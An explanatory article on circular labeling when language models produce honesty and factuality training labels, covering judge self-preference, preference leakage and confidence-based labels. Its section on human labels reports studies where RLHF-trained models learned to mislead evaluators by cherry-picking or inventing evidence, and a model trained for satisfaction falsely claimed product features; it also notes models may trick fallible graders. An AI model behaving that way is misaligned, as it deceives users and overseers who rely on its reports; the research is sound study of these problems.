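# Circularity when language models label the data used to train honesty

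## How language models came to label honesty data, and what circularity means

Language models learn to predict text, and developers then train them further to act as assistants. Some of this further training is for honesty, because developers want a model to answer questions correctly and to report accurately on its own work. This training needs labels, which are judgements about training examples, such as true or false, honest or dishonest, better or worse. The person or model that supplies the labels is the labeler (or, when it scores answers, the judge or grader), and the model that learns from them is the student. People used to do most of this labeling, but language models now do much of it, and sometimes the labeler is the student itself or a closely related model.

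Using a language model to label honesty data is circular when the labels depend on the same beliefs that the training is meant to correct or the test is meant to check. For example, a model that has learned the myth that people use only 10% of their brains will label that claim true. Training on this label cannot correct the error, and neither can a test reveal it if the same model does the grading.

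### What a label can record

"Honest" covers several properties, and a labeler needs different information to judge each. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which proposes standards for AI systems, draws the main distinction in logical terms. A system is truthful if it states S only when S is true, honest if it states S only when it believes S, and undeluded if it believes S only when S is true. "Sincere" is a less ambiguous word for "honest" in this sense. A sincere and undeluded system is also truthful, but a sincere system with false beliefs will state falsehoods in good faith.

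Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as the standard, partly because an evaluator can check it without determining what a model believes. They also saw a problem with rewarding sincerity alone. If training also rewards stating a falsehood, a model can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood.

Labeling sincerity requires evidence about belief or conduct. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's belief in a statement from the probability p that the model gives it in a multiple-choice question. The paper compares p with y, which is 1 if the model asserts the statement in conversation and 0 if it denies it. Its index of indifference to truth is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between p and y. A score near 1 means the model's claims bear little relation to its beliefs. Sincere models and consistent liars both score near 0, but r is positive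 for sincere models and negative for liars. Neither p nor y shows whether the statement is true.

Source quality, or whether the document behind a claim deserves trust, is separate from whether the claim is true, since a worthless page can support a true claim and a careful reference work can be wrong. Evans and colleagues noted that when a model retrieves its facts from reliable sources, much of the problem shifts to constructing those sources, which somebody then has to label.

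### How labels reach the student

The simplest method is filtering. A labeler picks the good texts or answers from a set of candidates, and the student learns to imitate them. Evans and colleagues suggested giving more weight to textbooks and academic papers, and annotating other texts for truthfulness.

To label a preference pair, the labeler sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers commonly use many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts the score the labeler would give a new answer. They then adjust the student to score well with the reward model. When people make the choices, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

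A grader can also score each answer directly, and reinforcement learning then uses the score as the reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that when training GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and used the scores as a reward.

How much damage a flawed label can do depends on how it is used in training. If labels are used to filter data, the student model sees only the mistakes in that data. In reinforcement learning, the student tries many answers and repeats those that score well, so it can find errors in the labeler that nobody had noticed. OpenAI acknowledges that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders even when their own reasoning indicates uncertainty.

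### From a human answer key to model judges

In early work, people decided which answers counted as true. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, for instance what happens if you smash a mirror. They tested an initial set on GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, and dropped the questions it consistently got right. They then added 380 untested questions to the remaining 437. They gave each question true and false reference answers and a supporting source, often a Wikipedia page.

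Under the answer key, a claim counts as true only if it is literally true of the world, whatever a tradition or belief system holds. An answer of "no comment" also passes, so Lin and colleagues scored informativeness separately. In practice, the key follows published expertise where it conflicts with popular belief. The key contains some errors, and an outside checker disagreed with it on 7 of 100 sampled questions, though Lin and colleagues suspected that some of these disagreements were the checker's mistakes.

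The best model Lin and colleagues tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. They attributed this to imitation, arguing that a model that is better at predicting human text is also better at reproducing human misconceptions.

People marked the answers in these main results, which was expensive, so Lin and colleagues also built an automatic judge. They fine-tuned a smaller GPT-3 model on 6,900 of their own reference answers and about 15,500 model answers that people had labeled true or false. This "GPT-judge" agreed with human markers on 90–96% of answers from model families that it had not trained on. That range slightly overstates its skill, since calling every answer from the largest GPT-3 false would have agreed 80% of the time. Lin and colleagues still regarded human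 evaluation as the gold standard. The judge tended to wrongly mark long or qualified answers false, including a human's reply that ugly ducklings become swans "in the fictional Hans Christian Andersen tale". A student model trained against this judge could therefore have learned to drop its qualifications.

In the same year, Evans and colleagues asked what it would take to hold AI systems in general to such a standard. They proposed penalising "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Some institution would have to decide which statements count as negligent falsehoods, and other AI systems would have to help as AI systems came to know more than their human evaluators.

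Such an institution could enforce a party line, because it can reward only what it judges to be true, and a model trained on its verdicts learns to agree with whoever runs it. Evans and colleagues raised this danger themselves, referring to Orwell's Ministry of Truth. They described how a politically appointed panel might make flawed judgements that persist because later judgements rely on AI systems the panel had already certified as truthful. They proposed letting AI systems state dissenting views with suitable caveats, and grounding verdicts in external evidence rather than precedent. These would help, but neither remedy establishes who should weigh the evidence when the evaluators share a mistake.

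Model labels moved into training in 2022 with Constitutional AI, a method from the developer Anthropic in which a model compares answers against written principles. By August 2025 OpenAI was measuring GPT-5's factual errors with a model grader that could search the web. Models also supply answer keys for benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, used GPT-4o to label answers to its factuality questions as accurate or inaccurate. It then kept only the items on which a Claude model agreed, discarding around 30%. This filter can't catch mistakes that both models make.

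### Why human labels are no clean alternative

Going back to human labelers would not solve the problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a student model trains on human approval. Their models answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for their choice. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to decide which option was correct. The true answer came from several people who had worked without a time limit.

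After training, the evaluators approved the model's answers more often, although the answers were barely more correct. They accepted 41.0% of its wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The model learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence. On programming tasks, where evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, again with little gain in correctness.

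These models were small by current standards, and evaluators with more time would presumably have caught more errors. But time pressure does not fully explain the result. The reward model behind the 65.1% figure was trained on judgments from people who were told to do their best with no time limit, and training against it still produced answers that misled the next group of people.

Liang and colleagues found that a model became less sincere after it was trained for user satisfaction. They tested it before and after training in a simulated shop, where the assistant could see a product's features and the user saw only the price. When a feature was left blank in the product's record, the model claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of replies before training and 84.5% after. When the record showed that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's multiple-choice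 answers suggested that it had mainly stopped reporting the truth rather than lost track of it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants and 19 models. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Raters who reward whatever convinces them may therefore be favoring less accurate answers.

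Some evidence also suggests that model graders now check facts better than people do. OpenAI had people independently assess claims that its web-searching grader had assessed, and the people and the grader agreed 75% of the time. When the disagreements were inspected, the grader tended to have correctly caught more errors. This supports using the grader, but inspecting disagreements cannot reveal errors that both the people and the grader missed.

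### Scattered errors and systematic errors

Every labeler makes mistakes, and the pattern of those mistakes matters as much as their number. Suppose a labeler judges 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong.

If the labeler's errors are scattered, no simple rule predicts where they fall, so a student model can still learn the correct pattern behind the labels. This requires enough examples and a student that does not simply memorise them. In the best case, the student becomes more accurate than its labeler.

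Now suppose that all 100 errors endorse popular myths. These labels follow a rule, roughly "what people often say is true", which the student can learn as easily as any other, and more data of the same kind reinforces it. The student reproduces the labels exactly, so its true accuracy is 90%, but it scores 100% when the same labeler marks the test. The student that learned the truth despite the scattered errors gets every claim right, but it would score 90% if its own labeler marked the same 1,000 claims with the same errors, so the less accurate student would get the higher score.

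Adding labelers reduces only scattered errors, not the ones that labelers share. Evans and colleagues imagined an ensemble of AI supervisors, built by different developers from different data, whose individual biases would largely cancel. If three labelers each err independently on 10% of claims, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. If all three err on the same claims because they learned the same myths, the majority is still wrong on 10%. Evans and colleagues recognised that errors common to all the systems would remain, but they did not test how independent such systems would be.

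Passing an error on and hiding it are separate harms, and either can occur alone. A developer who trains on the myth-believing labeler's judgements but tests against an independent answer key will see the 90%. A flawed judge can also hide errors that a student learned elsewhere, such as from its original training text. Hiding is usually easier to prevent, since a few hundred independently verified answers can reveal that a test score is wrong, whereas clean training may need many thousands of good labels.

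### The argument that model judgement is circular by construction

Better models might reduce the labeling errors discussed so far. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes a different problem, which it argues better models cannot fix. Suppose an AI agent, a language model that calls software tools and acts on the results, consults a "risk expert" tool that is really another language model. The tool returns "high risk", and the agent's software records this as an observation, on a par with a reading from a database, although nobody has observed anything. The paper uses the term "semantic laundering" for this process, in which a guess gains the standing of a fact by passing through a trusted interface.

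The argument depends on their definition of warrant, meaning what entitles a system to rely on a claim. Warrant is a chain from observations to the claim by way of admissible rules of inference. A step strengthens it only by adding a new observation or a new validated rule, one whose correctness has been established outside the model, such as a mathematical derivation. Romanchuk and Bondar then assume a system with three features:

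- It treats the agent's statements and the tools' outputs as the same type of thing.
- It accepts tool outputs as observations, whatever kind of tool produced them.
- It lets model-generated statements influence which claims count as established.

They conclude that in such a system, claims help to certify other claims of the same kind, and circular justification is unavoidable. They apply this conclusion to model judges, whose verdicts on a model's answers are also generated statements. A stronger judge produces better verdicts, but they still aren't based on observation. Much the same reasoning applies to training, because a model's label of "true" looks the same in the dataset as a label that somebody checked.

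The argument is conceptual, with no experiments, and it concerns justification rather than accuracy. A labeler that was right 99% of the time would add no warrant by this definition, yet a student could become much more accurate by learning from it. The argument does show that nobody can learn how good the labels are from the labels alone. Romanchuk and Bondar also hold that calibrating the judge does not solve the problem. That seems too strong, since an error rate measured on comparable questions is itself an observation and gives some reason to trust the judge's next verdict.

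One reply is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Finding the prime factors of a large number may take enormous effort, but multiplying them together to check them is quick. Similarly, a model may be able to confirm that a cited document contains a quotation it could not have found itself. A labeler can then correctly mark answers it could not have produced. Checking helps much less with misconceptions the labeler shares, because a model that has learned the false claim that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis will approve it. Lin and colleagues found evidence that such falsehoods do not come from a lack of ability. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on their original questions, but better after the researchers changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia.

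The other reply is that a labeler can have information the student lacks, which Romanchuk and Bondar's definition allows as a "new observation". Evans and colleagues wanted evaluators to use facts that emerged after a statement was made. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks with a disabled tool or a missing image and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish. The developers knew the right answer because they had created the obstacle. A grader with web access also has more information than a student answering from memory, but its labels are only as reliable as the pages it finds. Evans and colleagues expected AI systems to eventually write most of the text on the web, in which case a grader that looks up a claim may be reading what an earlier model wrote about it.

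## Model judges that favour their own answers

A model often has to label its own answers or those of a closely related model. A developer may ask a model to choose between its own draft and another model's, or may use one model both to write the training answers and to grade the model trained on them. This can lead to self-preference, which is a judge's tendency to favour its own answer over another model's answer of equal quality.

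In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked language models to compare summaries of news articles, and the models tended to pick the summaries they had written. The models could distinguish their own summaries from others to some extent. Those that did this better favoured their own more strongly, which suggested that judges recognise their own writing and reward it.

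But a judge can prefer its own answer because that answer is better, so some later studies looked separately at cases where the judge's own answer was worse. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) used mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, where an answer key or a test run shows which answers are right. Judges still chose their own wrong answers fairly often, which looked like bias.

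Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, proposed another explanation. Suppose a model fails an algebra problem and later compares its wrong answer with a correct one. It may pick the wrong answer because it still cannot solve the problem, and it might have picked the same answer even if another model had written it.

### Separating self-preference from ignorance

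Their method starts from s, the probability that judge J votes for its own answer over the answer of a reference model R. The average of s over all questions is the self-preference score, SP. Acc is J's true win rate, meaning the share of questions on which its answer really is the better one according to an answer key or some other outside verdict. The bias is the difference between them:

Bias = SP − Acc

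This difference combines two kinds of mistake. Let ILSP ("illegitimate self-preference") be the average of s on questions where J's answer is worse than R's, and LSP ("legitimate self-preference") the average where it is better. Then:

Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The first term, unearned credit, is the share of questions on which J votes for its own answer when it is worse, and the second, unrecognised merit, is the share on which J votes against its own answer when it is better. Suppose J's answer is better on 70% of questions, and J votes for its own answer 90% of the time when it is better and 50% of the time when it is worse. Unearned credit is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, unrecognised merit is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the bias is 0.15 − 0.07 = 0.08.

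Because the two terms can cancel, Roytburg and colleagues concentrated on ILSP. But a high ILSP does not show self-preference either, because a judge that decided every verdict by coin toss would have an ILSP of 50%.

They therefore added a control. For each question on which J's answer was worse than R's, they found another model K whose answer was also worse than R's, and had J compare K's answer with R's. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two votes:

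Δs = s(J's answer against R's) − s(K's answer against R's)

The question is equally hard in both comparisons, but only one includes an answer J wrote. If the average Δs is reliably above zero, J favours its own bad answers over those of other models. A paired t-test checks whether chance could explain the result.

Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies with this control added, using 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. The nine datasets covered mathematics, code, exam questions, reading comprehension, translation, general requests, truthfulness and two collections of news summaries. The judges compared each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the answer shown first.

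In one of their comparisons, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, judged answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. In 559 cases where its own answer was the less truthful one, it gave that answer an average probability of 37.6%. In the control, where another model's inferior answer took its place, the probability was 28.5%. Self-preference therefore explains 9.1 percentage points of the original figure. The other 28.5 points, about three-quarters of the total, would have gone to an inferior answer whoever wrote it. On mathematics problems, the same judge showed no self-preference, giving its own wrong answers 32.9% and other models' wrong answers 37.6%.

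Across the experiments, the control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The abstract describes 89.6% as the share of self-preference that the statistically significant results cover, but the introduction treats it as an average reduction, and the conclusion puts the remainder at 10.4%. The results table also supports reading it as an average, since its reductions average 89.6% over 50 combinations of judge and dataset, leaving out the four on news summaries. Some of these reductions exceed 100% because the judge favoured other models' bad answers over its own. They raise the average, which would be about 85% if they were counted as 100%.

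After the correction, self-preference was still statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations, and more of it tended to remain in the larger models. On MMLU, a test of multiple-choice exam questions, the corrected figure for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the smallest model tested to 19.3 for the largest. On the news summaries from the 2024 study, the effect reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than they favoured other models' inferior summaries. This reversal may be overstated, because the substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better written.

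This way of matching answers is approximate, because two answers can both be worse than a third without being equally bad. Roytburg and colleagues tried a stricter version on the mathematics, code and exam questions, using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Eight of the 11 judges then showed no self-preference on average, but Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B still favoured their own version by roughly 8 to 13 points. These three must have responded to how the answer was argued or worded, because belief in the wrong answer would have favoured both versions equally.

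The truthfulness results rest on a majority vote of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, on which of two answers was more truthful. If these models repeated the same misconception as the judge, the judge's vote for it would have counted as correct. The control can still show whether a judge treats its own answers differently, but its estimate of how often the judge endorses falsehoods depends on the accuracy of the majority vote.

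### Two later studies with different controls

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models and found no tendency for more capable models to judge more fairly. Each model answered 100 general requests, and two models outside the group, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10. Yang and colleagues treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equally good. They measured how often each model picked its own answer over an equally good one in both orders of presentation. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model picked a designated answer in both orders when two other models had written the pair.

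Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three did neither. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%. Thirteen of the models were competent judges, meaning they identified a clearly better answer at least 80% of the time. Of these, six substantially favoured themselves, four substantially favoured others, and three were close to neutral.

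This control differs from the one Roytburg and colleagues used. The two answers in each pair are about equally good, so the experiment cannot show whether a judge would accept a wrong answer from anyone. Yang and colleagues meant the baseline to subtract a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, but it removes less than they intended. Each pair of other models' answers is counted in both directions, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict twice, whatever its tastes. A judge that both likes and writes bulleted lists would still appear to favour itself. The quality scores are also uncertain, since the two scoring models' ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.66.

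In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having models select text instead of writing it. They gave ten models the same pool of 200 one-sentence story elements, such as events and characters, and asked each model 30 times to choose the 20 most useful for a story. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had made each one.

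Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. They also excluded two judges that gave nearly all selections one of two adjacent scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, effectively zero.

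They then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. Judges scored selections labelled "your own" 0.43 points higher on average than those attributed to "another language model". The true author made no significant difference. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score.

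The experiment cannot include a control with equally wrong answers, because no selection of story elements is right or wrong. It also removes the style that might let a judge recognise its own text, so it cannot rule out self-preference in ordinary answers. The effect of the labels still matters for training because some methods ask a model to review a draft that the prompt describes as its own, though developers can easily leave that description out.

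### Students that learned from the judge

A judge may also favour a student model trained on its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. The three teacher models then judged the students against one another on two standard sets of open-ended questions.

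The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of its comparisons with Gemini's student when GPT-4o judges, and 40% when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50%, so its win rate with its own teacher as judge is 20% above that average. The leakage score is the average of this gain for the two students. Both judges see the same answers, so the gain cannot come from one judge seeing better work, though a difference in the judges' skill could contribute.

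The average score for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini it was 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, at −0.1% and 1.7%, but these two may still have judged unfairly, because any preference that both judges share cancels out of the score.

Li and colleagues then varied the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers, using GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral students:

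| Relation of the answer-writing model to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

The effect was therefore almost as strong when the judge's answers reached the student through an intermediate model. A developer who buys or downloads training data may not know about such a link. Mixing in other data reduced the score roughly in proportion, but Li and colleagues found no safe threshold.

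Leakage was much weaker when the teacher supplied labels instead of answers, with the score falling from 23.6% to 5.2%. In this test, the teacher chose the better of two answers to each prompt, and the student trained on these choices by direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. A choice between two answers carries less of the teacher's style than a whole answer, whose tone and layout the student also copies.

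Other results also suggest that judges favour their own students' answers mainly because of style. Automatically paraphrasing the answers to remove stylistic features cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. The effect was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did no better than guessing. The answers did contain identifying features, since a small classifier trained for the task told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. A judge can evidently favour familiar features without identifying whose they are, which weakens the self-recognition explanation.

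Preference leakage therefore mainly makes test results misleading. If a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's answers and then uses the teacher to grade the student, the student may appear to have improved because its answers resemble the teacher's. The score does not show that the student has learned the teacher's factual errors, although training on generated answers can pass those on too.

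### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a judge does not know the answer. They collected 1,200 answers by six models to 200 questions. Forty of the questions covered mathematics and reasoning and came from MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots. The other 160 were new business and finance questions with answers written by experts. Three analysts with degrees in financial subjects used an expert answer key to mark each answer correct or incorrect. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

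Five of the six models then judged the same answers. Krumdick and colleagues separated the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. They also tested each judge with no reference answer in the prompt, with one it had written, and with one written by a person. The table shows how closely four of the judges agreed with the human analysts, measured by kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

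| Judge | Knew the answer, no reference | Did not know, no reference | Did not know, own reference | Did not know, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Three of the four judges were much less reliable on questions they could not answer. The fourth, Yi, was about equally poor on questions it could and could not answer. The estimates for the failed questions are rough, with a margin of about 0.12 for GPT-4o, but the drop is large. A developer who looked only at overall agreement might miss the drop, particularly with a strong judge that fails few questions. GPT-4o answered about 70% of these questions correctly, and its overall agreement without a reference was 0.48.

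Asking the judge to solve the question first helped little on questions it had failed, because its own solution was wrong. Giving GPT-4o a human-written answer roughly tripled its agreement with the analysts on those questions, to about the level it reached with the same help on questions it had answered correctly. The quality of the reference could matter more than the quality of the judge. Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller model, agreed with the analysts more often with good human references than GPT-4o did with references written by models.

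GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's reference answers to these questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asked for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference answer was 0, on the grounds that the points lay on a straight line, but the area is 3. A judge that relied on this answer would mark a correct response wrong.

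The judges in this study date from 2024 or earlier. Current models could presumably answer more of the questions, but the problem would remain because developers would then use those models to label harder ones. Good references also take a lot of work. Each finance question took about an hour to create, and someone checked every reference answer at least twice.

### Why ignorance matters more for truth labels

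In reinforcement learning, the judge typically scores several answers by one student model to the same question, and only their relative scores matter, so a self-preference bonus that the judge gives to everything the student writes cancels out. Gaps in the judge's knowledge still matter, because they affect which of the student's answers scores highest. Self-preference does more harm when the answers come from different models, as when a developer filters a mixture of answers by the judge and by other models, or compares competing models on a leaderboard.

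Ignorance also causes more error than self-preference in most of the measurements by Roytburg and colleagues. Even without self-preference, their three judges would have given the less truthful answer between 17% and 29% of the vote on TruthfulQA. An impartial judge with the same knowledge would therefore supply many false labels, mostly on the questions where the student most needs correct ones.

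The harm these labels do depends on whether the judge's errors are scattered guesses or systematic mistakes, such as belief in a myth. None of these studies separates the two. An average probability of 40% for wrong answers could come from a judge that is unsure about every question, or from one that is certain and wrong about 40% of them. Krumdick and colleagues used mostly financial calculation questions, where popular misconceptions probably matter little, so their low agreement figures may reflect a good deal of guessing.

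Self-preference and lack of knowledge also need different remedies. A developer can reduce self-preference by hiding authorship or choosing an unrelated judge. Yang and colleagues also reduced it by an average of 31.5% in the four models that favoured themselves most, by making the judge compare answers on five criteria separately. Hiding authorship or separating the criteria does not help a judge that doesn't know the right answer. An unrelated judge helps only if it knows more, and unrelated models often make the same mistakes.

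Another option is to verify a small sample of the judge's labels and use it to correct the rest statistically. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of verified labels needed to measure the model's performance by more than half. An evaluation that would need 1,000 verified labels without the judge would still need at least 500 with it.

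## Factual accuracy trained on a model's own confidence or on reference documents

A judge grades much more reliably when it has a correct reference answer, but references for long answers are expensive. Professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one model-written biography of a well-known person, and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested two automatic substitutes, one that looked claims up in Wikipedia and one that relied on a model's own confidence. Its models are long outdated, but it used the same training method with both kinds of label, so it directly compares labels with and without outside information.

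### One training method with two kinds of label

Both versions of the method, known as FactTune, began with the same answers. Llama 1 7B, a small model from Meta, wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 questions about common medical conditions. GPT-3.5 split every answer into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951". The versions differed in how they scored these claims:

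- For the Wikipedia labels, a small Llama model trained for fact-checking compared each claim with the Wikipedia article on the person or condition and decided whether the article supported it. An answer's score was the share of its claims that had support. This procedure is called FActScore.
- For the confidence labels, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama 1 answered it 20 times. If the most common answer came up 18 times, the claim scored 0.9. An answer's score was the average over its claims.

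Tian and colleagues then paired the answers to each prompt and marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Ten biographies produced up to 45 pairs. They trained Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. Llama 1 supplied the confidence scores for both models, so Llama 2's labels came from its predecessor.

The table shows the results for Llama 2, with claims counted per answer. The first row is for a version that imitated all the sampled answers without any truth labels.

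| Labels | Biographies: correct claims | Biographies: false claims | Biographies: share correct | Medical: correct claims | Medical: false claims | Medical: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 | 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 | 4.8 | 70.4% |
| Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78.3% |

Training on confidence labels removed about as many false claims from biographies as training on Wikipedia labels did. But the student trained on Wikipedia labels also gave five more correct claims per biography, while the student trained on confidence labels gave about one fewer. On medical questions, confidence labels improved accuracy roughly half as much as Wikipedia labels did. For Llama 1, they raised accuracy on these questions only from 63.0% to 64.2%, and false claims per answer rose from 6.3 to 6.9.

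The test favoured the student trained on Wikipedia labels, because FActScore both produced those labels and marked the student's answers. Tian and colleagues therefore had people check Llama 1's answers. In this check, training on Wikipedia labels raised accuracy from 58.2% to 84.6% on biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% on medical questions. The medical gain was still large, but about a third smaller than FActScore had measured. The checkers used the same Wikipedia articles, so they would have missed any errors in the articles. They did not check answers from the student trained on confidence labels.

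*FLAME* (2024) built preference pairs in the same way, applying FActScore to 4,950 biographies. With this approach, a preferred answer may still contain false claims, which the student learns along with the true ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels individual sentences instead, so its student learns only from the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer.

### What confidence labels can and cannot correct

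Confidence is informative because a model tends to repeat the same answer when it has learned a fact and to vary its answer when it is guessing. If 20 attempts at a birth year produce eight different years, and the most common appears five times, the claim scores only 0.25. Leaving the year out then raises the biography's average score, so the student learns to omit its guesses. This requires no new knowledge, which fits the finding that false claims fell while correct claims did not increase.

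FactTune's confidence score measures how consistently the model answers a question, even if the claim being scored gives a different answer. If 18 of the model's 20 answers about which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays are "cello", the claim that he plays the flute also scores 0.9. In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) scored the claim itself. They showed the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the score. The remaining steps were much like FactTune's.

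This self-assessment produced mixed results with Llama 2 7B. The share of supported claims in its biographies rose from 40.5% to 42.7%. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite misconceptions, its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 28.9% to 43.2%, but the share of truthful written answers fell from 50.4% to 44.5%.

Another version did better, reaching 46.5% on biographies and 55.1% for truthful written answers. The model was first trained to judge answers to about 82,000 questions from Wikipedia and a collection of test tasks, using labels that came from comparing its answers with answer keys. Zhang and colleagues describe their approach as relying on the model's internal knowledge, but this version had also learned from outside information about when the model tends to be wrong.

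They also measured how often the model rated a correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. Before practice, Llama 2 scored 79.8% on common-sense questions but only 51.3% on TruthfulQA, so its self-assessment was almost useless on the questions most likely to involve a shared myth. It also scored low on medical exam questions, at 52.8%, perhaps because it lacked the relevant knowledge. After practice, its scores rose to 84.7% on common-sense questions and 59.0% on TruthfulQA.

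An invented example shows how confidence labels can reinforce a myth. Two short biographies of Napoleon both state that he was born in Corsica, which scores 1.0, and that he became emperor in 1804, which scores 0.9. Biography A adds the false claim that he was unusually short, which scores 0.95 because the model calls him short in 19 of 20 answers. Biography B adds the true claim that his father was a lawyer, which scores 0.45 because the model gives that answer only 9 times out of 20.

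Biography A averages 0.95 and biography B 0.78, so A is preferred. Training then makes the student more likely to repeat the myth and less likely to mention the father's profession. Taking 200 samples instead of 20 would only measure the false belief more precisely. Direct self-assessment could do further harm by giving a low score to the correct statement that Napoleon was of about average height. Checking the biographies against an accurate article would reverse the preference, because the article would support all three claims in B but only two in A.

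Such confident errors are common in small models. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) grouped Llama 3.1 8B's answers by confidence and found many wrong answers in every group, including the most confident. The analysis does not show how many of these errors were popular myths.

### Training a model to refuse when it is reliably wrong

Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models describes a procedure called knowledge probing, in which Llama 3 reads a passage from its own training text and writes a factual question about it. Llama 3 then answers the question several times, and a Llama 3 judge compares the answers with the passage and rates whether each one is informative. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, which the developers use as a training example.

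In the Napoleon example, an accurate passage would show that "short" was wrong every time, and the student would learn to decline the question but not learn Napoleon's actual height. If the passage repeated the myth, the wrong answers would be marked correct. Meta acknowledged that the training text is not always correct and added a limited set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where false statements are common.

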